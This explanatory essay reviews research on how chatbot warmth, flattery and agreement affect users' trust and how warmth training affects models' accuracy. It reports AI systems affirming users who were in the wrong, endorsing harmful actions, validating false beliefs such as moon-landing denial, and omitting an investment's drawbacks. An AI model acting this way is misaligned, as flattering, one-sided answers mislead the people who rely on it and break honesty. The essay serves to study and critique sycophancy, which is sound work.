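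Changing a chatbot's manner may also change its advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, compared an extroverted AI adviser with a conscientious one. Each of the 31 participants tried both. They played an investor, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends, discussed four stocks with the adviser and then ranked the stocks. The researchers compared each ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and averages 0 for random orders.

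Rankings made with the extroverted adviser had an average correlation of 0.12 with the expert's, compared with 0.26 for those made with the conscientious adviser. Yet people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, rating their willingness at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious one. Takayanagi and colleagues warn that an adviser's personality may lead investors to put more trust in worse advice.

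The evidence that people preferred the extroverted adviser is stronger than the evidence that it harmed them. Each ranking covered only four stocks, so two sets of about 30 random rankings would often differ by as much as these did. Emotional trust was almost the same for both advisers in the full sample, at 5.15 and 5.04. It differed clearly, at 5.24 against 4.71, only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well, and emotional trust was one of seven ratings the researchers tested in that group.

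A companion study with 29 people gives better evidence that trust is a poor guide to quality. An adviser that took the investor's preferences into account produced rankings with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.11 for one that didn't. The correlation was 0.48 when the adviser identified those preferences reasonably well and −0.23 when it got them wrong, which means people then tended to prefer the wrong stocks. But they rated both advisers' knowledge of the stocks at 5.69 and reported about equal emotional trust in the two. People who don't know much about investing can hardly tell from a conversation whether the advice suits them.

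The effect of the extroverted adviser's tone can't be separated from the effect of what it told people. It used more positive words, but the researchers also found that it emphasized the attractions of an investment and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced account. An investor who hears only good news may choose badly whatever the adviser's tone. The instructions may have caused the omissions, because they made the extroverted adviser low in conscientiousness as well as outgoing and agreeable. A fairer test of warmth would give a friendly adviser and a reserved one the same list of risks to mention.

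## Flattery and sycophancy

An investor who notices that a chatbot's advice is cheerful still can't easily tell which drawbacks it leaves out. Many chatbot replies mix praise, sympathy and agreement, which may each affect the reader differently.

Suppose Priya plans to leave her job and spend her £30,000 savings on a soup café. She shows a chatbot her business plan. The cost table is careful and allows for a broken freezer, but the plan depends on selling 200 bowls a day in a village of 900 people. Each reply below contains only one kind of approval.

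| Kind of approval | Reply |
|---|---|
| Deserved praise | "Your cost table is thorough. But you won't sell 200 bowls a day, so don't resign." |
| Flattery | "You have a rare gift for business! But you won't sell 200 bowls a day, so don't resign." |
| Validation of a feeling | "After a year of planning, of course you're excited. But you won't sell 200 bowls a day, so don't resign." |
| Agreement with a claim | "Selling 200 bowls a day is realistic. The rent is too high, though, so don't resign." |
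| Agreement with a course of action | "You won't sell 200 bowls a day. Resign and open the café anyway." |

Only the last reply tells Priya to go ahead, and it contains no friendly word.

Readers often can't tell from a single reply whether praise is flattery. If a chatbot calls every cost table thorough, the compliment is flattery even when the table deserves it. Sycophancy is hard to identify for the same reason, but asking the opposite question can help. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user who asks whether films are getting longer is likely to get an affirming reply, and so is a user who asks whether they are getting shorter, although both replies can't be right. The paper opens with an exchange in which Google's Gemini-3-Pro called a proposed paper on sycophantic AI "strong, timely, and high-impact". That description may well be accurate,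 but it is poor evidence of the topic's merit if the chatbot would have said the same about most other topics.

Researchers don't always distinguish between these kinds of approval. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, notes that people use "sycophancy" for validating beliefs, elaborating on them, effusiveness and emotional mirroring. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in 2026, uses "social sycophancy" for affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A chatbot can affirm users this way while contradicting them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it rejects the stated belief but says what the person probably hoped to read.

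### Why flattery works on people

In 1964 the psychologist Edward Jones published a book on ingratiation, the behaviour people use to make someone like them. Flattery is one form, and others include doing favours, showing interest and agreeing. Jones noted that ingratiators usually want something, such as a pay rise or a loan. Roos Vonk, in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, explains that onlookers easily recognise such a motive when a junior employee flatters a manager, because the employee obviously depends on the manager's goodwill. The manager is less suspicious, because people like to think well of themselves and have little reason to examine something pleasant they have just heard. *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, Vonk's 2002 paper, is about this difference.

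A friend reading over Priya's shoulder might laugh at "a rare gift for business", while Priya wonders whether it is true. She may have even less reason for suspicion than Vonk's manager, since a chatbot has no pay rise to gain. The company that runs it benefits if she comes back, but she may not think of the company while she reads.

Flattery can leave a good impression even on people who recognise it as insincere. In experiments published in 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave 55 students a leaflet from a fictional department store that praised them blatantly. They measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, and asked about the store again three days later, according to HKUST, the researchers' university. The students allowed for the store's obvious motive in their considered opinions, but their instant reactions stayed favourable. The American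 Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* adds that people felt better about themselves after compliments they knew to be insincere. Chan and Sengupta suspected that the effect came from a simple wish to feel good, which Scientific American links to most people's tendency to consider themselves above average.

A favourable instant reaction to a shop is a modest effect, and it might not hold for a decision as large as Priya's. But it means that asking people whether they believed a compliment is a poor way to find out whether it affected them.

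### Praise from a computer

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether people also respond to flattery from a machine. Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer, which gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work. Even so, compared with people who received generic feedback, they reported better moods, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise.

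The theory of computers as social actors predicts this result, but the experiment was very small. With about 14 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or larger, so the researchers could have missed it if flattery worked noticeably less well than sincere praise. They also concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people, but no participant received praise from a person, so that conclusion depends on a comparison with earlier studies.

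The experiment also measured only feelings and ratings, and someone can enjoy a compliment without taking the advice that follows it. A much larger replication of the same research programme's politeness experiment found no effect, which is a good reason to repeat this one before relying on it.

### Compliments combined with a change of position

A chatbot can praise users and also adopt their opinions. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately in an experiment where 224 American adults discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o, typically for about six minutes. They chose the topic because opinions on it were fairly evenly divided in a pretest (45 per cent positive, 40 per cent negative).

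Every version of the chatbot began with the benefits and risks of self-driving cars and then asked for the participant's view. The adaptive versions then argued only for the participant's side, while the consistent versions kept giving both sides. Complimentary versions were warm and full of praise, and neutral versions used a professional style without praise or emotion. Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity by judging whether its replies seemed artificial or insincere, and whether it was pretending in order to please them. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean the chatbot seemed more authentic.

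| | Adapts to the user's opinion | Keeps giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting to the user lowered authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it by 0.38 points when it was neutral. The two effects differed significantly (p = .033). But the standard errors in the paper suggest that neither effect would be significant on its own, so the evidence is stronger that compliments changed how agreement came across than that neutral agreement made the chatbot seem more sincere.

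Sun and Wang conclude that adapting reduced trust in the complimentary chatbot and increased it in the neutral one. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from a statistical model in which adaptation affects authenticity, which in turn affects trust. They measured authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so people who trusted the chatbot for other reasons may have rated it as more sincere. The estimated effect on cognitive trust, which covers reliability and expertise, was small and only just distinguishable from zero.

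In the same experiment, compliments also increased the sense of human contact from 3.56 to 4.10, and people who felt more of it trusted the chatbot more. Adaptation made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which was also associated with higher cognitive trust. A chatbot that praises and agrees could therefore lose some trust by seeming insincere but regain it by seeming more human and less irritating.

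The experiment also did not fully separate praise from agreement. The instructions for the complimentary versions suggested the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which is agreement. Participants using the complimentary version that still gave both sides could therefore read that they were absolutely right, followed by several reasons they might be wrong. Participants also rated the complimentary versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), so the experiment may provide little evidence about the effects of lavish praise.

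Participants interpreted the chatbot's agreement in different ways. Among those whose chatbot both praised them and adapted to their views, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man whose chatbot adapted in a neutral tone noticed the agreement but attributed it to his own arguments ("I think I was making good points"), although the chatbot's instructions would have made it agree with the opposite points too.

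The adaptive, neutral version also had the highest share of participants who kept or strengthened their original attitude, at 72.9 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for the neutral version that gave both sides. This is weak evidence of influence, because the figure includes people whose attitude stayed the same, and attitudes did not change significantly overall.

### Agreement about facts

People can react badly to agreement when they want a correct answer. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as what month Napoleon died in. Participants first gave their own answer. Half then consulted standard ChatGPT, and half a version instructed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question, but using it was optional for the other two.

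Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version. The second figure may overstate their trust, because following a chatbot that endorses your first answer means keeping that answer.

The agreeable version was also often wrong. To separate distrust caused by its errors from distrust caused by its agreeableness, Carro showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among users of the agreeable version, self-reported trust in language models fell clearly in those who saw the correct answers (p = .0016), but the change in those who didn't could have been due to chance (p = .26). These ratings suggest that discovering the errors caused much of the loss of trust.

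The comments suggest that agreement mattered too. Sixteen people who never saw the correct answers followed the agreeable version throughout, yet 15 of them called its responses unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 gave its tendency to agree as the reason. A chatbot that agrees with any month suggested to it can't help someone who wants to know the month Napoleon died.

Carro describes the agreement as highly exaggerated, so users of an ordinary chatbot might not spot it so easily. She also excluded 70 of her original 170 participants, some because they had not followed the instructions and others because the agreeable version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The malfunction could happen in only one group, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in more than the chatbot they used.

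### Advice on personal conflicts

A user who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister can't look up who was right, and people often tell such stories in a way that favours themselves. Cheng and colleagues first examined how 11 language models respond to these stories, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

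Three experiments tested how such affirmation affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model in a live eight-turn chat. The table shows the differences in ratings, on seven-point scales, between people who received affirmation and those who did not.

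| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation. This is stronger evidence than the ratings because people had to produce the apology themselves, though the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

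The first experiment best separates the effects of tone and agreement because it presented both affirmation and criticism in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not significantly change the effect of affirmation. Affirmation raised how right people felt by two points, with a margin of error of about a third of a point. If the estimate for tone is about as precise, the experiment could have missed a small effect of tone, but not one close to two points.

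People gave higher quality ratings to the replies that affirmed them, trusted the source of those replies more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. After the live chats, willingness to return was 0.61 points higher with the sycophantic model. Training on such preferences would reward sycophancy, as apparently happened with the GPT-4o update.

In the second experiment, participants gave the same reply a moral trust rating about a point higher when they thought a person had written it. But affirmation changed their judgement of the conflict about as much under the AI label as under the human one, so trusting the chatbot less evidently did little to reduce its influence.

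Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation only with disapproval, because readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The experiments can't show how much of the difference between the two conditions came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt. This matters for judging the harm of sycophancy, since an adviser who says nothing about blame might leave people about as unrepentant as a sycophantic one.

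It is also unclear whether the people in the live chats were wrong to think they were in the right. The forum had at least given a verdict on the imagined conflicts, but nobody independently judged the real ones. According to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case a model that criticised them would have given the worse advice.

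Real conflicts also produced smaller effects than imagined ones. People who had been in a quarrel had information the chatbot lacked, and many had probably made up their minds long before. A single chat may still understate the effect of regular use. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, who has found that models tend to become more sycophantic as a conversation goes on.

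### One-sided facts and validation

Affirmation can change someone's mind through the arguments it supplies or the pleasure of being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, separates these two influences in political conversations. Across three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. In the first experiment, a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats, which provided a baseline that the experiments on personal conflicts lacked.

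The third experiment, with 1,183 people, also separated chatbots that supplied facts from those that only validated or disagreed, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on people's attitudes, and validation for most of the effect on their enjoyment. "Validation" here meant affirming a political view without giving evidence, which goes further than accepting a feeling.

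For Priya, this would mean that "You're so right to believe in this!" makes the conversation more enjoyable, while five accurate reasons why soup is popular make her more confident in the café. Those reasons could still mislead her if the chatbot never mentions the size of the village.

Participants in these experiments saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In their second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

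### What people notice

These results could be consistent if people become suspicious of obvious praise but mistake quieter agreement for an honest assessment. Readers can notice a compliment and ask why it is there. But an argument for their own view looks like the result of weighing the evidence, and they can't see the arguments the chatbot left out.

In the political experiments, people judged a chatbot instructed to affirm their views to be unbiased, which supports the idea that agreement can go unnoticed. Carro's participants did notice it, but they wanted a fact, the agreement was blatant, and the alternative was a chatbot that usually gave the correct answer. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the alternative was a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly. People may well prefer agreement to criticism, but a correct answer to agreement.

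The evidence that praise arouses suspicion is weaker. In Sun and Wang's experiment, a chatbot that complimented users but still presented both sides scored no lower for authenticity than a neutral chatbot that also presented both sides. Praise seemed insincere only when combined with agreement. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation also reduced the moral trust gained from a warm style, by an estimated 0.57 points, but the margin of error extended almost to zero.

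Suspecting flattery may not protect people from it. Affirming replies changed people's judgement of a conflict about as much in a warm style as in a neutral one. Chan and Sengupta's students also kept a good impression of a store even though they had recognised its motives. No experiment covered here has tested whether users warned about a chatbot's agreement resist it better than unwarned users.

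Questionnaires can't fill this gap. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* introduces a scale of students' perceptions of AI sycophancy, adapted from a scale of ingratiation at work. Students who perceived more sycophancy in their AI tools also reported less control over their own learning and more dependence on AI. But the man who thought a chatbot agreed with him because he made good points, when it had been instructed to agree, would presumably have given it a low sycophancy score.

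Vonk's explanation also still needs a direct test with chatbots. Researchers would show the same flattering reply to the person who had asked for advice and to someone with no stake in it, then ask both how sincere the reply seemed and whether the advice was sound. The experiments on imagined conflicts are only a partial test, because every reader was asked to take the side of the person receiving the reply.

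## Warmth training and the accuracy of the model

Most experiments on users try to change only the tone and keep the facts the same. Training a model for warmth can change both, because it adjusts numerical values that produce both. A warm chatbot may therefore mislead people simply because it is wrong more often.

### Why tone and content may change together

People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. If Rosa tells a friend, "I feel awful. I've got some old antibiotics, and I think they'll clear up this cold," the friend might reply, "Oh, you poor thing! I hope they help." In a medical leaflet, Rosa would read that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't work on viruses. In human writing, "you poor thing" therefore probably appears more often where a correction is missing than where there is a blunt one.

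A language model learns which phrases tend to go together. Fine-tuning that makes sympathy more likely may also increase the likelihood of sentences that usually accompany it, even if every training example is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that warm models would lose accuracy for this reason, especially when a correct answer means contradicting the user. They also suggest a second possible cause: the people who rated replies during the models' earlier training may have preferred warm replies to correct ones. Their experiments measure the loss of accuracy but can't distinguish between these explanations.

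### Five models and four sets of questions

The five models were Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of adjustable values. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions for rewriting the training replies. These forbid emoji and most greetings, so the results concern a sympathetic manner and not warmth expressed through greetings and emoji.

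The researchers tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (the disinformation part of MASK) and medicine (MedQA). They used 125 questions on conspiracy theories and 500 from each of the other sets. They reworded the medical questions to sound like a user's, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. Two of the researchers also marked a sample, and GPT-4o agreed with one 90 per cent of the time and with the other 86 per cent.

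Error rates rose on all four sets after warmth training, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. Asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, one original model answered that they were and that the evidence was overwhelming, while its warm version replied that "there are lots of differing opinions out there" (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*). Another warm model, asked about the well-known hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack, called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

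Each question also came in versions with an added remark. The user might say they were sad, angry or happy, express closeness to the model, admire it, order it about, or describe high or low stakes. Any version, with or without a remark, could also include a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. With no remark, warmth training raised errors by an average of 7.4 points. The increase was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and 5.2 when they expressed admiration. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

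In an analysis covering every kind of remark, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals when users stated a false belief and 7.6 points more when they did not. Warmth training therefore increased sycophancy towards the user's mistake by about 3.4 points, and the rest of the 11-point gap is a general loss of accuracy.

### Why the headline figure is 10 to 30 points

The study's summary gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which seems to conflict with an average of 7.4. The 2025 version resolves this by listing each model's results separately. The table shows how many points warmth training added to the error rate.

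| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Simple average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The simple averages differ slightly from the main results, which come from logistic regressions. Five models and 18 versions of each question give 90 combinations. Errors rose by 10 points or more in about a third of these and by more than 20 points in only four, all involving Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's increase stayed below 10 points throughout. The range of 10 to 30 points therefore describes the worse cases rather than typical ones.

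Rocher and colleagues' press release restates the percentage-point range as a relative increase, "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". The average relative increase across the four question sets was actually 60 per cent, mainly because the original models made few errors about conspiracy theories. The statement that warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm false beliefs also describes a relative increase.

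The effect of a user's sadness varied by model. On plain questions, the warm version of Llama-8B was almost as accurate as the original. When the user added a sad remark, the warm version's accuracy fell 12 points and the original's did not change, so a developer who tested only plain questions would have missed the problem. For GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the accuracy gap between the warm and original versions was smaller when users expressed sadness. The advice that warm models are least reliable for unhappy people therefore rests on three of the five models.

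### Other explanations for the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models' overall capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores mostly held steady, but Llama-8B fell by 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o fell from 84.3 to 82.2 per cent on the same test, a small drop but more than chance would easily produce. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Most of the warm models evidently still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in open conversation.

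Reply length explains little of the effect of warmth training on errors. Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Leaving refusals out of the scores may have slightly inflated the accuracy of two of the original models. The researchers did this on every question set except the one on conspiracy theories. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and its warm version refused 50, and the figures for Llama-8B were similar. If the originals refused mainly the questions they would have got wrong, part of their lead on medicine comes from not answering. Refusals can't explain the overall result, because GPT-4o refused about equally often before and after warmth training and still lost accuracy.

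In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the comparisons. So the warm models' loss of accuracy doesn't come from fine-tuning on these conversations alone.

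It is less clear how much of the gap comes from warmth and how much from coldness. On plain questions, cold training made Llama-70B 7.1 points more accurate, and warm training made it 4.8 points less accurate. Instructions to be direct and focus on information may make a model's answers more accurate, whether or not sympathy makes them less so. To separate the two effects, researchers would need models trained on the same replies in their original tone.

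### Asking for warmth in a prompt

When Ibrahim and colleagues used a written instruction to ask for warmth, instead of training models to be warm, the losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. Qwen-32B became 4.1 points less accurate on plain questions and 9.3 points less accurate when users stated a false belief. But Llama-70B became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions and improved in 15 of the 18 versions. It did worse when users were mistaken and also sad, angry or in a situation with a lot at stake. Those exceptions fit the idea that warmth makes it harder for a model to contradict users, but Llama-70B's overall results don't show a loss of accuracy.

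Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tried the instruction used by Ibrahim and colleagues on two further models, along with milder and more selective instructions. GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics fell with each increase in warmth, from 91.5 per cent with a plain instruction to 84.6 with Ibrahim and colleagues' instruction, which also lowered its general-knowledge score from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. In Llama-8B, the same instruction raised the mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent but halved the score on medical reasoning. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long instruction happened to help Llama-8B set out its reasoning. If so, a prompt's wording can affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to warmth.

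### Did the rewriting change the content?

GPT-4o was supposed to make the training replies warmer without changing their meaning. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals by hand, which is too few to rule out occasional changes. If 5 per cent of the rewrites had altered a fact, a random sample of 50 would still have a 1 in 13 chance of containing none of them.

According to the 2025 version, the researchers made the cold training replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact lost in the first rewriting would probably be missing from the cold replies too, yet the cold models stayed accurate. This is some evidence that missing facts did not cause the warm models' errors. But the second rewriting would also have removed anything the first had added, such as a comforting hedge or a "you're right to wonder". The instructions for the warm rewriting asked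 for validation of feelings, which easily turns into endorsement of a belief. The warm models may therefore have learned some agreement directly from the examples, not only by association with a warm tone.

### A neutral comparison

Shi and colleagues supplied the missing comparison, though only for small models. They rebuilt the training set from the same public source of conversations, on a larger scale, with 15,870 of them. They then fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion values on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Three of their tests, on general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, use the same question sets as the earlier study. Averaging over these three gives the following changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

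| Model | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

Training on the conversations without added warmth harmed accuracy about as much. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the errors is a mismatch between long, varied chats and short factual questions, rather than warmth. They say this mismatch causes a model to lose some of the behaviors it needs to answer the questions.

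That conclusion is too strong for the larger models in the earlier study. The cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o barely lost accuracy, though they should have if fine-tuning on such conversations were harmful in itself. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, and both differences make damage from the training itself more likely. Neither team fine-tuned a large model on the original replies, so we don't yet know how much of the 7.4 points a neutral tone would have avoided.

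The two studies also differ on unhappy users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, and their warm models did not consistently lose more accuracy than the untrained ones. However, these models were trained on different data from those in the other study, and the averages combine four emotions, which could hide an effect of sadness alone. Their sycophancy test does little to resolve the difference, because it covers opinions on politics and philosophy, and the small models sided with the user more than 90 per cent of the time before any training, which left little room for an increase.

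Another reason for caution is that all five models in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them with far more capable ones. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate of the five and one of the smaller losses in accuracy, which may mean that warmth training affects better models less. But one model is weak evidence of a trend, and Llama-70B did not clearly do better than the much smaller Llama-8B.

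### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the errors

Ibrahim said in an interview that warmth and sycophancy are separate dimensions of a chatbot's personality (Dolan, 2026, *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually*). If so, it should be possible to train for one without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might provide. A chatbot trained this way might tell Rosa, "You poor thing, colds are miserable. Antibiotics won't help with this one, though, and they could upset your stomach."

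Measurements inside models suggest that a developer could, in principle, increase a model's praise without increasing its agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares the directions in a model's activations that correspond to praising the user, agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with a user who is wrong. The praise direction is nearly at right angles to the other two at every layer. The two agreement directions are almost the same in the early layers (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means identical), but their similarity falls below 0.2 in the middle layers. However, ordinary training may not keep praise and agreement separate. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues trained to make a model more relationship-seeking also made it much more sycophantic.

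Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests, with direct replies for mathematics and logic, firm ones for users' mistaken claims, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. They also made a version in which every reply was warm. Even training on the all-warm version lowered scores on the three question sets above by only about half a point. But it also added little warmth by one measure. Empathy in counselling replies, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5, changed by between −0.39 and +0.14 points, whereas warm training on the larger set had added 0.8 or more in two of the three models.

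Warmth still lowered scores on one test, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The all-warm version scored 7 to 29 points lower than the mixed-tone version across the three models. Since only the tone of the replies was meant to differ, this is some of the better evidence that indiscriminate warmth makes a model less honest. A preliminary attempt to reward empathy through reinforcement learning, with one model and one training run, also weakened honesty and factual recall.

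Changing the training conversations can help with a different risk, that warm models will comply with harmful requests. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. The resulting models stayed warm and generally refused harmful requests more often than models trained on ordinary warm rewrites.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was too formal. The company described the changes as subtle touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. A small change in wording may well do no measurable harm. But OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* acknowledges that the company's tests had also generally looked good before the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. Some expert testers had been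 uneasy about that model's tone, and the company had not told its testers to look for sycophancy. An internal test is reassuring only if it includes conversations where the problem appears, such as one with a user who is both upset and mistaken.

### When both effects combine

A warm chatbot could mislead people both by making more errors and by making people more willing to accept them. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20 per cent of its answers wrong, and its users accept 40 per cent of those wrong answers. They then accept errors in 8 per cent of all answers (0.20 × 0.40). The average accuracy loss of 7.4 points would raise the error rate to 27.4 per cent. The fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues implies that the acceptance rate would rise from 40 to 58 per cent for a given person.

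| Chatbot | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | Accepted errors, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Less accurate only | 27.4% | 40% | 11.0% |
| More readily believed only | 20% | 58% | 11.6% |
| Both | 27.4% | 58% | 15.9% |

Each effect alone adds about 3 or 4 points to the share of answers that mislead someone. Together they add almost 8 and roughly double the share, because people also accept the extra errors more readily.

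These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because they come from different models, tasks and kinds of warmth. Given the margin of error for acceptance alone, accepted errors could be between 11.5 and 19.7 per cent. The calculation also depends on people accepting new errors as often as old ones. If a warm model's extra errors consist of agreeing with what the user already believed, as when it tells Rosa that the antibiotics should help, users would probably accept far more than 58 per cent of them.

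## How warm a chatbot should be

Even if warmth can make a chatbot less accurate and its users readier to believe it, a cold chatbot can also do harm, for example if a curt reply discourages a frightened person from asking the next question. Developers have to pick some tone, and they can't do so from experiments alone, because they also have to weigh a comforting evening against a small risk of dependence.

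### Warmth by default

One position is that chatbots should be warm unless the user asks otherwise. Its supporters can argue that many people come to chatbots upset and feel better after a kind reply. People may also tell a friendly chatbot about an embarrassing symptom or a debt, which it can't help with unless they mention it. Finally, someone in distress is unlikely to look for a setting that makes the chatbot warmer.

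There is good evidence that a chatbot's replies can make people feel heard. The evidence that friendliness makes people more open is weaker. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking models, it made them only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts.

The comfort doesn't seem to last, which is the main difficulty for this position. The same trial found no gain in well-being after a month, and more distress at parting from the chatbot. A defender can reply that comfort on a bad night is worth having even if it has no effect a month later, just as a good meal is. That is a fair answer for someone who has an occasional bad night, but less so for someone who talks to the chatbot every evening.

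### Restraint by default

One argument for the opposite position is that a chatbot's friendliness is hardly evidence of good intent, so any extra trust it attracts is unearned. Users may not discount the friendliness, since people can enjoy praise that they know is automatic. The harm may also fall on a small group whom the developer can't identify in advance. According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users send messages that may indicate heightened emotional attachment. That is 150,000 people in every 100 million, although the estimate doesn't show that the chatbot's tone caused the attachment.

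Commenters on *AI craziness mitigation efforts* discussed a strict version of this position. One recalled a principle that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, should choose the reply "least intended to build a relationship with the user". Another raised the serious objection that, for some users, a chatbot may be the only relationship from which they could build others.

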